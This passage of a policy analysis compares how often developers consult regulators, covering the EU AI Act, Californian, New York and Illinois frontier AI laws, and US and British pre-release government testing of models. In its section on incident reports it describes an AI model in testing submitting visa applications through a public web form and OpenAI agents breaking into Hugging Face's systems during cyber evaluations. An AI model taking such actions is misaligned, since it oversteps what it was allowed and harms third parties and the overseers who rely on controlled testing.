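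A list would be unusually informative, because outsiders can roughly estimate how long it should be. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10²⁶ operations and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank. If all eighteen were on sale in the EU and the Commission had received twelve notifications, developers would have notified it of about two-thirds of them. The true number of models is probably higher, since Epoch can estimate compute only where developers reveal enough about their training, but models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Even so, the range of plausible totals is far narrower than for British data protection consultations.

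### The firm's own exemption under Article 6

Elsewhere in the AI Act, the provider decides first whether its system is high-risk. The Act lists high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants, marking exams and assessing who can get credit. Under Article 6(3), a provider can decide that a listed system is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk, for instance if it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a person to assess. A listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk.

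A company might sell software that sorts job applications by language before a recruiter reads them. It could reasonably call this a narrow procedural task and claim an exemption from the high-risk rules. If it later adds a feature that ranks the most promising applicants first, the exemption probably no longer applies, but the company makes that judgement too. It has an incentive to claim the exemption, because a high-risk system needs risk management, technical documentation, human oversight and a conformity assessment.

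The provider classifies its own system, as under the GDPR, but this leaves a public record. The provider has to write down its reasoning before it sells the system, register the system in an EU database, and show the reasoning to the authorities if they ask. The Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement in 2025, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept it on the ground that it remained crucial for market surveillance and public accountability.

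However, the Omnibus deleted the entry's list of countries where the system is on sale and its short summary of why the provider considers the system low-risk. A journalist or a rejected applicant will be able to see that the provider claims the exemption and which condition it relies on, but not why it thinks the condition applies. An authority can still request the full assessment, but it will have less information for deciding which entries are doubtful.

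The penalty rules also favour the provider. The Act provides for fines where a provider misclassifies a system in order to avoid the requirements, so an authority would have to show that this was the provider's purpose. The British data protection regulator faced a similar difficulty with Snap.

The Omnibus did not change Article 6(3), but it narrowed the high-risk class for AI inside regulated products such as lifts and toys. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), AI used only for convenience, efficiency or quality control no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people. A recital states that the provider determines whether a system's purpose is safety.

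The duties for systems on the list of high-risk uses will not apply until 2 December 2027, so nobody can yet measure how often providers exempt themselves. Once the duties apply, the database should show how many providers claimed the exemption. It won't show providers that wrongly concluded that their system was not on the list, because they will think they have nothing to register.

### Three American state laws

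The United States has no federal law that requires developers to notify the government before releasing a model, and Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up only voluntary testing. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws, which mainly require developers to publish information.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessment and discloses whether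 outside evaluators took part.

California gets some information that the public does not. A developer must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It must also regularly send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally, which may include unreleased ones. But the office has no power to approve a model, and the developer can release it on the day it publishes the transparency report.

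The first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act required outside audits and protected whistleblowers, but legislators later removed both provisions. The text they passed in June 2025 still forbade developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act, due to take effect in January 2027, drops that ban and uses California's thresholds for compute and revenue. It requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, which is stricter than California's rule.

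The governor of Illinois signed a similar law in July 2026. As CSIS explains, it requires an outside evaluation, which California and New York leave to the developer. This may be the strictest requirement in the three laws, because an outside evaluator can find mistakes that a company has missed or prefers to ignore. But the law doesn't involve a regulator before release or make the developer wait for one.

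The US state laws may also not last in their present form. The Trump administration wants a light federal law that would override them, and an executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### The bill that California vetoed

Governor Newsom had vetoed a much tougher California bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. It would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost of over $100 million, and some modified versions of them. Developers would have needed the ability to shut a model down completely, and operators of large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were.

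SB 1047 would also have forbidden a developer to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. This is a stronger duty than publishing a report, but the developer would have decided for itself whether the risk was unreasonable, without needing a regulator's approval. It would have sent the state attorney general a statement of compliance within 30 days after release, and the attorney general could have sued if something went wrong.

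The maximum penalty in such a lawsuit would have been higher than it is now. For a first violation, it would have been 10 per cent of the value of the compute used to train the model, which is at least $10 million for any model the bill covered because of its training cost. Under SB 53, the maximum is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of revenue for any company that has to comply in full.

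CSIS concludes that the most burdensome proposals have failed, while those close to existing industry practice have become law. For example, California's legislators added an outside audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, and New York's legislators dropped theirs after fierce opposition. CSIS also found that no newer bill in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains a shutdown requirement.

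### Whether developers comply

There is little direct evidence so far. The company ratings that CSIS cites cover voluntary promises and mostly predate the laws. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. A separate tracker graded leading developers on the safety commitments companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B–, and the others got a C or worse.

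These grades show that some developers didn't keep promises that nobody could enforce. A fine and a public deadline might improve compliance, particularly with a duty as visible as publishing a document. If a company releases a frontier model in California without a report, competitors and journalists will notice within days.

It is harder to tell whether the reports are any good. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving the state ways to check their claims. A year after SB 53 passed, the report still treats basic matters as open, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework must be and how the state should sort the incident reports it receives. It argues that California must build up its capacity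 to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

Even if the leading developers all meet the deadline, these laws may have changed their behaviour very little, because they were already publishing safety frameworks and reports on new models before any state required it. The laws would matter more for a developer that would otherwise have stopped publishing, or for a new competitor that had never started.

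### Where judgement comes back in

Under a compute threshold, the developer doesn't make the first decision, whether the duty to notify applies. A company whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has to notify the European Commission even if it thinks the model is harmless.

Developers still count their own training compute, and outsiders can't easily check the figure. Using Epoch's public estimates, CSIS found that California's criteria would cover only xAI and OpenAI. Anthropic had none of the three models that Epoch placed above 10²⁶ operations, but it published a framework for SB 53 shortly before the law took effect. Companies know their own compute, and at least one complied without waiting for outside proof that it had to. A regulator that suspects a false count can ask for the training records, which is much simpler than proving what staff believed about a risk.

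The more serious weakness is that compute is only a stand-in for danger. In his veto message on SB 1047, Newsom warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones, or more so, and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, illustrated the problem by performing well at a reported training cost of about $6 million. New York's legislators responded by adding distilled models, which are trained on a larger model's output. They later removed this provision, which CSIS notes would have missed small, powerful models made in other ways.

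The EU lets the Commission designate such models even if they fall below the threshold. The Commission therefore judges the risk itself, but it first has to learn that the model exists and is dangerous. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have had the attorney general propose smaller developers for coverage and the legislature decide whether to cover them. The final law left this out.

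Under the Code of Practice, the developer of a model above the threshold defines its own levels of risk and decides whether the risk that remains after its safeguards is acceptable. It can also skip outside evaluation if it can't find a suitable evaluator, or if the model is similar enough to another model it considers safe. A developer that wanted to avoid outside testing would have a reason to overstate the similarity. Both decisions resemble the hospital's judgement of residual risk, but the AI Office can read and challenge the reasoning in the developer's documents.

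Incident reports also depend on judgement, since somebody has to decide whether an event was serious enough to report. A Michigan bill would explicitly let developers decide whether and how to report. The other laws set fixed deadlines, but a developer that classes a failure as minor won't treat the deadline as applying.

Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that documents about methods and results still leave out some of the most important decisions, such as what a company means by "safe" and when it stops testing. For example, two developers might each report that their model failed to help with a cyberattack, although one stopped testing after a week and the other after three months. Martino Lena proposes a public classification of these choices, under which developers would have to disclose their decisions but would remain free to make them.

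## Government testing before release in the United States and Britain

The laws in California, New York and Illinois require AI developers to publish documents, but none requires them to give the government a model before release. Several of the largest American developers do so voluntarily, under agreements with testing bodies in Washington and London, just as crop developers voluntarily consult the FDA. But in June 2026 the US government intervened in two releases within a fortnight, and it is now harder to tell how free developers are to refuse.

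### The testing agreements

Britain set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Both do pre-deployment testing, in which a government or other outside body tests a model before its release.

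Anthropic and OpenAI made the first American agreements in August 2024. According to MeriTalk, CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

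If the first of the 40 evaluations took place in late 2024, CAISI averaged about two a month, on models from a handful of companies. Britain's data protection regulator handled four consultations in a year from the whole economy. But NIST's total includes assessments after release and other research, and CAISI may have evaluated one model several times, so the total is not a count of models tested before release.

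Britain's AISI reported in December 2025 that it had tested more than 30 leading models since 2023, but it, too, gave no separate count of those it tested before release.

The developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, so that testers can find out what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities.

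Some government tests have led companies to fix security flaws. NIST (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had made security improvements after work by CAISI and AISI. According to OpenAI, CAISI found a way for an attacker to take control of the computer its ChatGPT Agent was using, and the company fixed the flaw within one business day.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the first two agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer. Five companies had signed agreements by May 2026, but Meta and Nvidia, which also develop frontier models, had not.

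For a time, American developers also had a legal duty to report. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations to report the training and their safety test results to the Commerce Department. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with CAISI, so the duty can't have been their only reason for taking part.

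### What the 2026 order asks for

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced cybersecurity abilities that could also help hackers. The announcement led to Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June. Section 3 of the order (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified test and a voluntary framework for using it.

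The test measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, sets the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

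The order allows the government up to 30 days of access before a developer releases a model to partners, but it sets no minimum. A developer that plans to give a new model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 October could give the government access on 1 September or wait until 28 September. The order also does not say how long the developer should wait between the release to partners and the release to everyone else. A draft from May, which the president chose not to sign, would have allowed up to 90 days of government access.

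The order creates no standstill like the GDPR's. The developer picks the release date, and the order does not forbid release before the testers have finished. Section 3 also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting of AI models.

That clause gives developers limited protection. It restricts what officials can do under Section 3, but Section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already hold under other laws. Section 5 also provides that the order creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government in court. If the government kept a developer waiting for 60 days, the developer could not sue on the ground that the order allows only 30.

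### Who decides whether a model is covered

Under Article 36 of the GDPR, an organisation judges its own residual risk, but under the order the NSA director decides whether a model is covered, and the developer decides only whether to ask. The rules for EU institutions before 2018 were similar, except that a data protection officer who was unsure about a project had to ask the regulator.

One advantage of keeping the NSA's threshold secret is that developers who don't know it can't train a model to finish just below it, whereas English builders know that the limit is 150 homes and can plan an estate of 149. A cautious developer may ask about every model. However, the order lets agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so the companies that work most closely with the government may learn roughly where the threshold is.

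A capability test also avoids the main weakness of counting training compute. An article in Tech Policy Press notes that developers can structure their compute to stay under a threshold, and that fine-tuning can change what a model does without crossing it. It argues that any trigger, whether a published number or a classified test, should be only a first screen. The government would also need to notice important changes after training and consider how the developer plans to release the model.

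The order's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very helpful to someone making a biological weapon could fall below the threshold. CAISI might still test such a model, because its agreements cover national security risks more broadly.

### Two interventions in June

On 12 June, ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was the version open to the public. Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the controls removed the models from public access altogether.

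These descriptions are compatible. Under American export rules, letting a foreigner use controlled technology can count as an export even if that person is in the United States. A company that sells access to a chatbot doesn't know the nationality of most of its users, so it would probably have to block all users to be sure of complying. By November Anthropic had released a newer version of Fable to the general public.

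The export controls rested on powers the Commerce Department already had, not on the new order, whose framework was not due until 1 August.

Two weeks later OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6. It had shown the government the models and its plans, and on 26 June it released them only to a small group of partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch but changed its plans at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

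Accounts differ on the government's part in choosing the partners. OpenAI wrote that it had told the government who was participating. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says the government had vetted them, and PYMNTS says the administration had approved them. Needing the government's approval for each customer is much closer to authorisation than notifying it of who will get a model.

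The next table sets these cases beside one from September, which the section comes to below.

| Models | What the government did | Means | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Restricted access by foreigners on 12 June | Export controls | Anthropic withdrew both from public access |
| GPT-5.6 | Asked for a limited launch | Request | Partners only from 26 June; broad launch cleared by 8 July |
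| Mythos 5.1 | Asked to test before Britain did | Request | American organisations only at first |

### A framework that few have read

The government finished the framework on time. A White House official confirmed this to CBS News on 3 August and said that industry partners would meet at the White House the next day to discuss it. The official gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House also would not disclose who had seen the document or when companies would start using it (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

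Some of the policy's contents leaked. Three people familiar with it said it would exempt open-weight models, which anyone can download and run (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The exemption is defensible because open models have not matched the best American ones. But if an open model ever did reach the threshold, an early test would be worth most there, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas a company that sells access to its model can switch it off if a problem appears, as Anthropic did in June.

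Large companies have an advantage because a new company can hardly prepare for a review whose rules only its competitors know. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, and that a coalition of groups from left and right wants the White House to publish the framework.

By early September federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the framework. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) also reports criticism from the campaign group Protect Democracy and the allegation that secrecy could hide corruption. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News, and in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed unknowns including which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with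 foreign governments.

### Whose testers go first

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

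The stated purpose, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. This makes some sense for a model that is good at finding software flaws, because if the government sees it first, it can look for weaknesses in its own networks and repair them. But Britain is a close ally, and its institute had already worked with CAISI on security tests.

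Anthropic seems to have complied. It did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that AISI had no access. Anthropic offered the model at first only to a set of American organisations, though it said it was working with the US government to widen access as quickly as possible. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

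AISI depends on developers' consent, so it could not insist on testing before release. Bloomberg calls it the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, but its budget and expertise did not help once a developer's home government objected.

The dispute ended quickly. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request and that American developers could again share models with AISI before release. Neither the companies nor the president's representatives immediately replied to questions about it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The reversal restored AISI's chance of early access, but developers still decide whether to share a particular model.

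### Incident reports and auditors

In September six frontier developers signed an accord with the White House, and President Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to implement it. He has called the accord "morally binding". Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that the task force's chair, Jay Clayton, may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards.

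The task force soon made demands that the accord's moral force could not guarantee companies would meet. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that one of its testing models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. The next day the task force announced that companies must report and repair such incidents, and called this a national security obligation. It named no penalty for companies that fail to do so, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

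The government therefore learned of the first application about five months after the model made it. It isn't clear when Anthropic noticed it. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but without a deadline, a company can't tell what counts as a delay. California's law sets a deadline of 15 days for most critical safety incidents.

Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls the announcement a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI firms. A formal system may follow. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Emil Michael, a defence official and one of the task force's vice chairs, is to build a reporting channel that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

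On 15 October the task force adopted its charter, which gives it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models (Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The task force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, but by early December it had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*).

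Incident reports can reveal problems that tests before release miss. Anthropic's visa applications came from a model in testing. During OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A review in the last 30 days before release would probably have come too late for either incident. The OpenAI agents were also running with reduced safeguards, like many of the models that CAISI receives, so government testers need secure facilities as much as developers do.

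### Licensing or collaboration?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the combined effect of the administration's steps is a licensing system that is voluntary "in name only". The government forced the withdrawal of one company's models, and within two weeks another company was delaying its launch at the government's request and then waiting for approval. Other developers could conclude that refusing such a request would be risky.

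The White House describes the same arrangement as collaboration. In the order, it writes of working "collaboratively with the private sector", calls the framework voluntary and says it does not impose licensing. A senior official defended the September request as "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", which suggests routine practice more than a reaction to one company. The GPT-5.6 restriction was also brief, and within weeks the administration gave up its demand to test before Britain did.

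An article in Just Security supports the White House's reading of the law. The administration would have needed an existing or new statute to create a mandatory licensing scheme. Without one, the scheme would soon fail in court. But this argument doesn't cover the June action against Anthropic, in which the Commerce Department relied on its export powers. The government can apply those powers to one model at a time without setting up a licensing scheme.

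The export controls that came ten days after the order do not legally contradict its promise, since Section 3 disclaims only powers that Section 3 might have given. The Center for American Progress nonetheless sees a stark contradiction, and a developer that relied on the promise might feel misled. The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. It objects mainly to the lack of public rules, court review and a role for Congress, and to giving so much discretion to a president with a record of retaliating against opponents.

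Other critics object to the lack of rules without calling the system a licence. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes case-by-case interventions that leave companies uncertain. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, told Politico that decisions came from an opaque, "almost vibes-based system", because the government had not hired the experts it needed. Stratfor warns that the restrictions could slow American companies and help Chinese rivals sell competing models abroad.

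No published American rule forbids a developer to release a frontier model without approval, so the system is not, strictly, one of authorisation. A company that released a model without telling anyone would apparently break no federal law. The closest parallel is the Irish data protection regulator's informal talks with Google and Facebook, in which the companies postponed launches that were legally permitted. The American government can make a stronger threat than the Irish regulator could, because it can cut off users' access to a model immediately.

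*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, also argues that the order rules out an equivalent of the FDA for AI but creates the benchmark that any mandatory system would need. Congress would therefore no longer have to start from nothing if it wanted to require approval.

Congress is now considering three serious bills. Hashim and colleagues explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would go furthest by requiring approval before release. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the administration already does. A developer would at least gain published criteria, but would lose whatever freedom it now has to refuse.

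### Why developers take part

Fear of intervention, the most obvious reason for signing, can't explain the early agreements, because OpenAI and Anthropic signed almost two years before the Commerce Department acted against a model. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed five weeks before it did, but by then Anthropic's announcement of Mythos had made some government response more likely.

Fear better explains why OpenAI accepted a limited launch than why it took part in government testing. OpenAI had worked with CAISI since 2024, but it accepted a limited launch only after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The timing doesn't prove that fear was the cause, since OpenAI may have wanted to release a model with strong hacking skills gradually anyway. Altman's complaint makes that less likely.

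AISI's tests were presumably as valuable to Anthropic in September as before, yet the company withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI once the US government objected. When the two governments' wishes conflicted, Anthropic followed the one that could block its product. This suggests that useful test results alone would not keep a developer in the programme if taking part had serious drawbacks.

The prospect of selling to the government also gives companies good reason to cooperate with testing. According to the Congressional Research Service, a national security memorandum of 5 June told agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. A company that already works with the agencies on testing may find it easier to persuade them that its model is safe to use. Losing the government's favour can also be expensive. The Defense Department has tried to designate Anthropic a "supply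 chain risk" in a dispute that began in February.

Contracts can't be the whole explanation either, because Anthropic was fighting the Defense Department in court for much of the time it was cooperating on tests. It may have hoped to repair the relationship, or it may have kept its dealings with the Commerce Department separate.

Developers also learn from the tests. Government experts may know classified attack methods, and the repairs of 2025 show that outsiders find flaws a company's own staff missed. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to strengthen public institutions so that they can evaluate models before deployment. OpenAI would probably not ask for this if it thought the tests were worthless, though a respected government test might also help it reassure customers or discourage stricter laws.

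Finally, testing has brought developers little unwelcome publicity, unlike a notice to the FDA about a food ingredient. CAISI's early agreements did not require anyone to publish what the testers found, so a developer could hand over a model, learn of any problems in private and fix them. This secrecy makes outsiders suspicious, but it may also make companies more willing to take part. The Congressional Research Service mentions one drawback for developers, that officials may ask probing questions about a model's design, training data and test results.

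### What outsiders can't measure

The senior official's remark about "every new frontier model" is the closest thing to a public claim about uptake, and nobody outside the government can check it. The government has not published the number of covered models or the number that developers submitted before release. Because the threshold is classified, even someone who knew every model on the market could not count the covered ones.

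Suppose developers released 20 advanced models in a year, and 12 of them exceeded the NSA's threshold. If the government had tested nine of those 12 before release, uptake would be 75 per cent. An outsider who guessed that all 20 exceeded the threshold would calculate uptake as 45 per cent, and one who guessed that only the nine tested models did would calculate it as 100 per cent.

The Congressional Research Service says the framework could miss risks if major developers decline to join, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the problems. Outsiders can't check whether any of these has happened without knowing who took part, which models were covered and how long the testers had each one. They also can't tell whether the government treats companies equally. The public knows of a few interventions, two of them against Anthropic, which is in an open dispute with the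 administration. That pattern could reflect a grudge, or the fact that Anthropic's models had the strongest hacking skills.

Developers sometimes mention government tests in the reports they publish with a new model, and California now requires the largest ones to disclose whether outside evaluators took part. A researcher could count these disclosures, but they would show only that a test took place, not whether the developer left out a finding or abandoned a model after a bad result. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues for verifiable evidence in place of faith in institutions, but with government testing the public has to trust both the developer and the government.

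The government could easily measure uptake. Once a model is on sale, the NSA can run its benchmark on it, whether or not the developer submitted it before release. The NSA could then count the released models that exceed the threshold and check how many of them it had seen in advance. The Fish and Wildlife Service can't do this for projects that no agency submitted to it, but anyone can pay to use a commercial AI model. The White House could publish both totals each year without revealing the benchmark, the threshold or any company's name.

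## Which design features change how often regulators are consulted

Few other regulators could measure uptake as directly as the NSA, so the last column of this table mixes shares, counts and estimates.

| Duty | Trigger | Who decides | Standstill | Cost of silence | Gain from consulting | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 36 | High risk after safeguards | The organisation | 8 to 14 weeks, sometimes longer | A fine, if anyone finds out | Advice, but not always | A handful of requests a year in most countries; share unknown |
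| EU institutions until 2018 | Listed kinds of processing | The institution; the EDPS if in doubt | Check due before the start, though many came late | A gap in the inventory that the EDPS could see | An opinion | About 117 notifications a year; incomplete |
| Swedish police | High risk after safeguards, or a risky kind of processing | The authority | Six weeks, plus a month | An order to consult; none in 2023–2025 | Advice | About six requests in 2025 from roughly seven authorities |
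| US environmental impact statement | Significant effects | The federal agency | Often years | A lawsuit | A stronger defence in court | Under 1% of reviews; share unknown |
| US species consultation | Project may affect a listed species | The federal agency | 60 days informal, 135 formal | A lawsuit that can halt the project | Permission for some harm | About 12,000 a year at one service; share unknown |
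| Australian species referral | Significant impact | The landholder | Until the government decides | Prosecution, if someone can prove the impact | Legal certainty | Under 7% of cleared potential habitat |
| US food ingredients | None (voluntary) | The company | None | Little, unless the product does harm | A letter to show customers | 26% to 72% of substances, depending on the estimate |
| US modified crops | None (voluntary) | The developer | None | Lost buyers and export markets | A letter for buyers and foreign regulators | Nearly all |
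| US new chemicals | Not on the official inventory | The inventory | Until the EPA decides | Unlawful production that customers can detect | Permission to produce | Over 1,200 submissions a year to 2005; share unknown |
| China's AI filing | Public service that can sway opinion | The provider, with checks by officials and app stores | Until officials accept the filing | Removal from app stores, suspension | Permission to launch | 1,245 filings by October 2026; many products probably missing |
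| EU notice of large AI models | Training compute | The compute count | None | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | A chance to argue for an exemption | No public count |
| US government AI testing | Secret capability threshold (voluntary) | The NSA, if asked | Up to 30 days, by agreement | Possible export controls | Security findings, goodwill | Unknown |

Organisations consult regulators most reliably when they need an answer before they can use what they have made. Without one, a chemical company can't start production and a Chinese start-up can't launch its chatbot. Customers can also create this pressure, as they do for crop developers.

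Visibility matters less than it might seem, because a satellite picture of cleared Australian woodland doesn't show whether the farmer had a duty to refer the clearing to a regulator.

### Where the cases drop out

A regulator can receive very few consultations even if organisations fail only moderately often at most of the steps. The next table shows this for an imaginary country whose organisations start 10,000 projects with personal data in a year. All the numbers are invented.

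| Step | Share that continues | Projects left | Features that change this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations start projects | – | 10,000 | Whom the duty covers |
| The project is inherently risky | 10% | 1,000 | Which activities the law counts as risky |
| The organisation assesses it | 50% | 500 | Clear lists for screening; an inventory that outsiders can check |
| The organisation rates the risk high after safeguards | 2% | 10 | A trigger based on kind or size; an outside body that does the rating |
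| The organisation consults | 50% | 5 | Penalty, delay, an informal route, a useful answer |

The regulator receives five consultations, about as many as in Britain or the Netherlands. If every organisation with a risky project assessed it, the regulator would receive ten. It would also receive ten if every organisation that found a high remaining risk consulted the regulator, and 20 if both happened.

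Changing the trigger has a much larger effect. If the law required consultation on every project with a high inherent risk, the 2 per cent step would disappear and the regulator would receive 250 consultations, even if half the organisations still skipped the assessment and half of the rest still did not consult the regulator. Under the current trigger, training and fines can't raise the count much unless they also change how organisations rate the remaining risk.

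Uptake in this example depends on how accurate the ratings are. If the ratings are right that 2 per cent of the risky projects had high remaining risk, and the same share holds for the 500 projects nobody assessed, then 20 projects should have reached the regulator and uptake is 25 per cent. If the true share was 10 per cent, 100 projects should have reached it and uptake is 5 per cent.

The European Commission's *First report on the application of the Data Protection Regulation* (2022), based on replies from 56 EU institutions, shows some of the stages at which cases drop out in practice before a regulator is consulted.

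| Outcome of the DPIA | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institution accepted the residual risk | 30 | 50 | 77 | 157 |
| Institution consulted the EDPS | 3 | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| Institution abandoned the project | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

If these rows don't overlap, the institutions accepted the remaining risk in 91 per cent of 172 cases. But an institution may accept a risk either because it is low or because it wants to go ahead anyway. Snap, for example, marked the risk to teenagers as both high and accepted.

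The counts are rough. The EDPS recorded only five prior consultations over the same three years, so some institutions may have counted informal requests. Its survey in early 2020 found 17 finished DPIAs, about half the number listed here for 2019 alone.

On either count, the new trigger introduced in 2018 reduced submissions by far more than the two-thirds that García Sánchez's figures could show. The institutions report about four consultations a year, down about 96 per cent from the 84 notifications a year between 2014 and 2017. The European Commission considers this fall expected because so many of the earlier notifications were routine.

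But four a year is also well below the roughly 21 notifications about the institutions' main work in 2017. Some of these cases may have become general requests for advice, which rose from 50 in 2018 to an average of 62 over the next three years. The EDPS noticed that these requests were increasingly about the institutions' main work.

### Whether it pays to come forward

An organisation that knows it has a high remaining risk still has to decide whether to consult. If it cares only about money, it will do so when

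A developer has reason to consult a regulator when the penalty for not consulting, multiplied by the chance of being caught, plus the gain from consulting, exceeds the value of the days lost to delay plus the expected cost of an unwelcome answer.

The next table applies this to the hospital that wants to buy a scan-reading system and to a frontier developer. SB 53 doesn't require developers to wait before deploying a model, so the second column uses a hypothetical duty to give the government 30 days with the model first, with SB 53's maximum penalty for violations. Values marked with an asterisk are invented.

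| | Hospital | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being caught | 1%* | 100%* |
| Penalty | €100,000* | $1 million |
| Gain from consulting | €10,000* | $5 million* |
| Days of delay | 98 | 30 |
| Value of a day | €500* | $2 million* |
| Expected cost of an unwelcome answer | €20,000* | $5 million* |
| Left side | €11,000 | $6 million |
| Right side | €69,000 | $65 million |
| Does it consult? | No | No |

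One per cent may even be too high for a British hospital. The ICO imposed two fines under the UK GDPR in 2024/25, and its reprimands fell from 31 to nine (Erdos, 2025, *The UK Information Commissioner's Annual Report 2024-25*). It investigated only 3 per cent of the data breaches organisations reported to it. A hospital that has told nobody about its risk score has even less reason to expect an investigation. The owner of an English café has more reason to expect enforcement, since the authorities took 5,898 formal enforcement actions over food hygiene alone in 2023–24, a comparison Erdos also draws.

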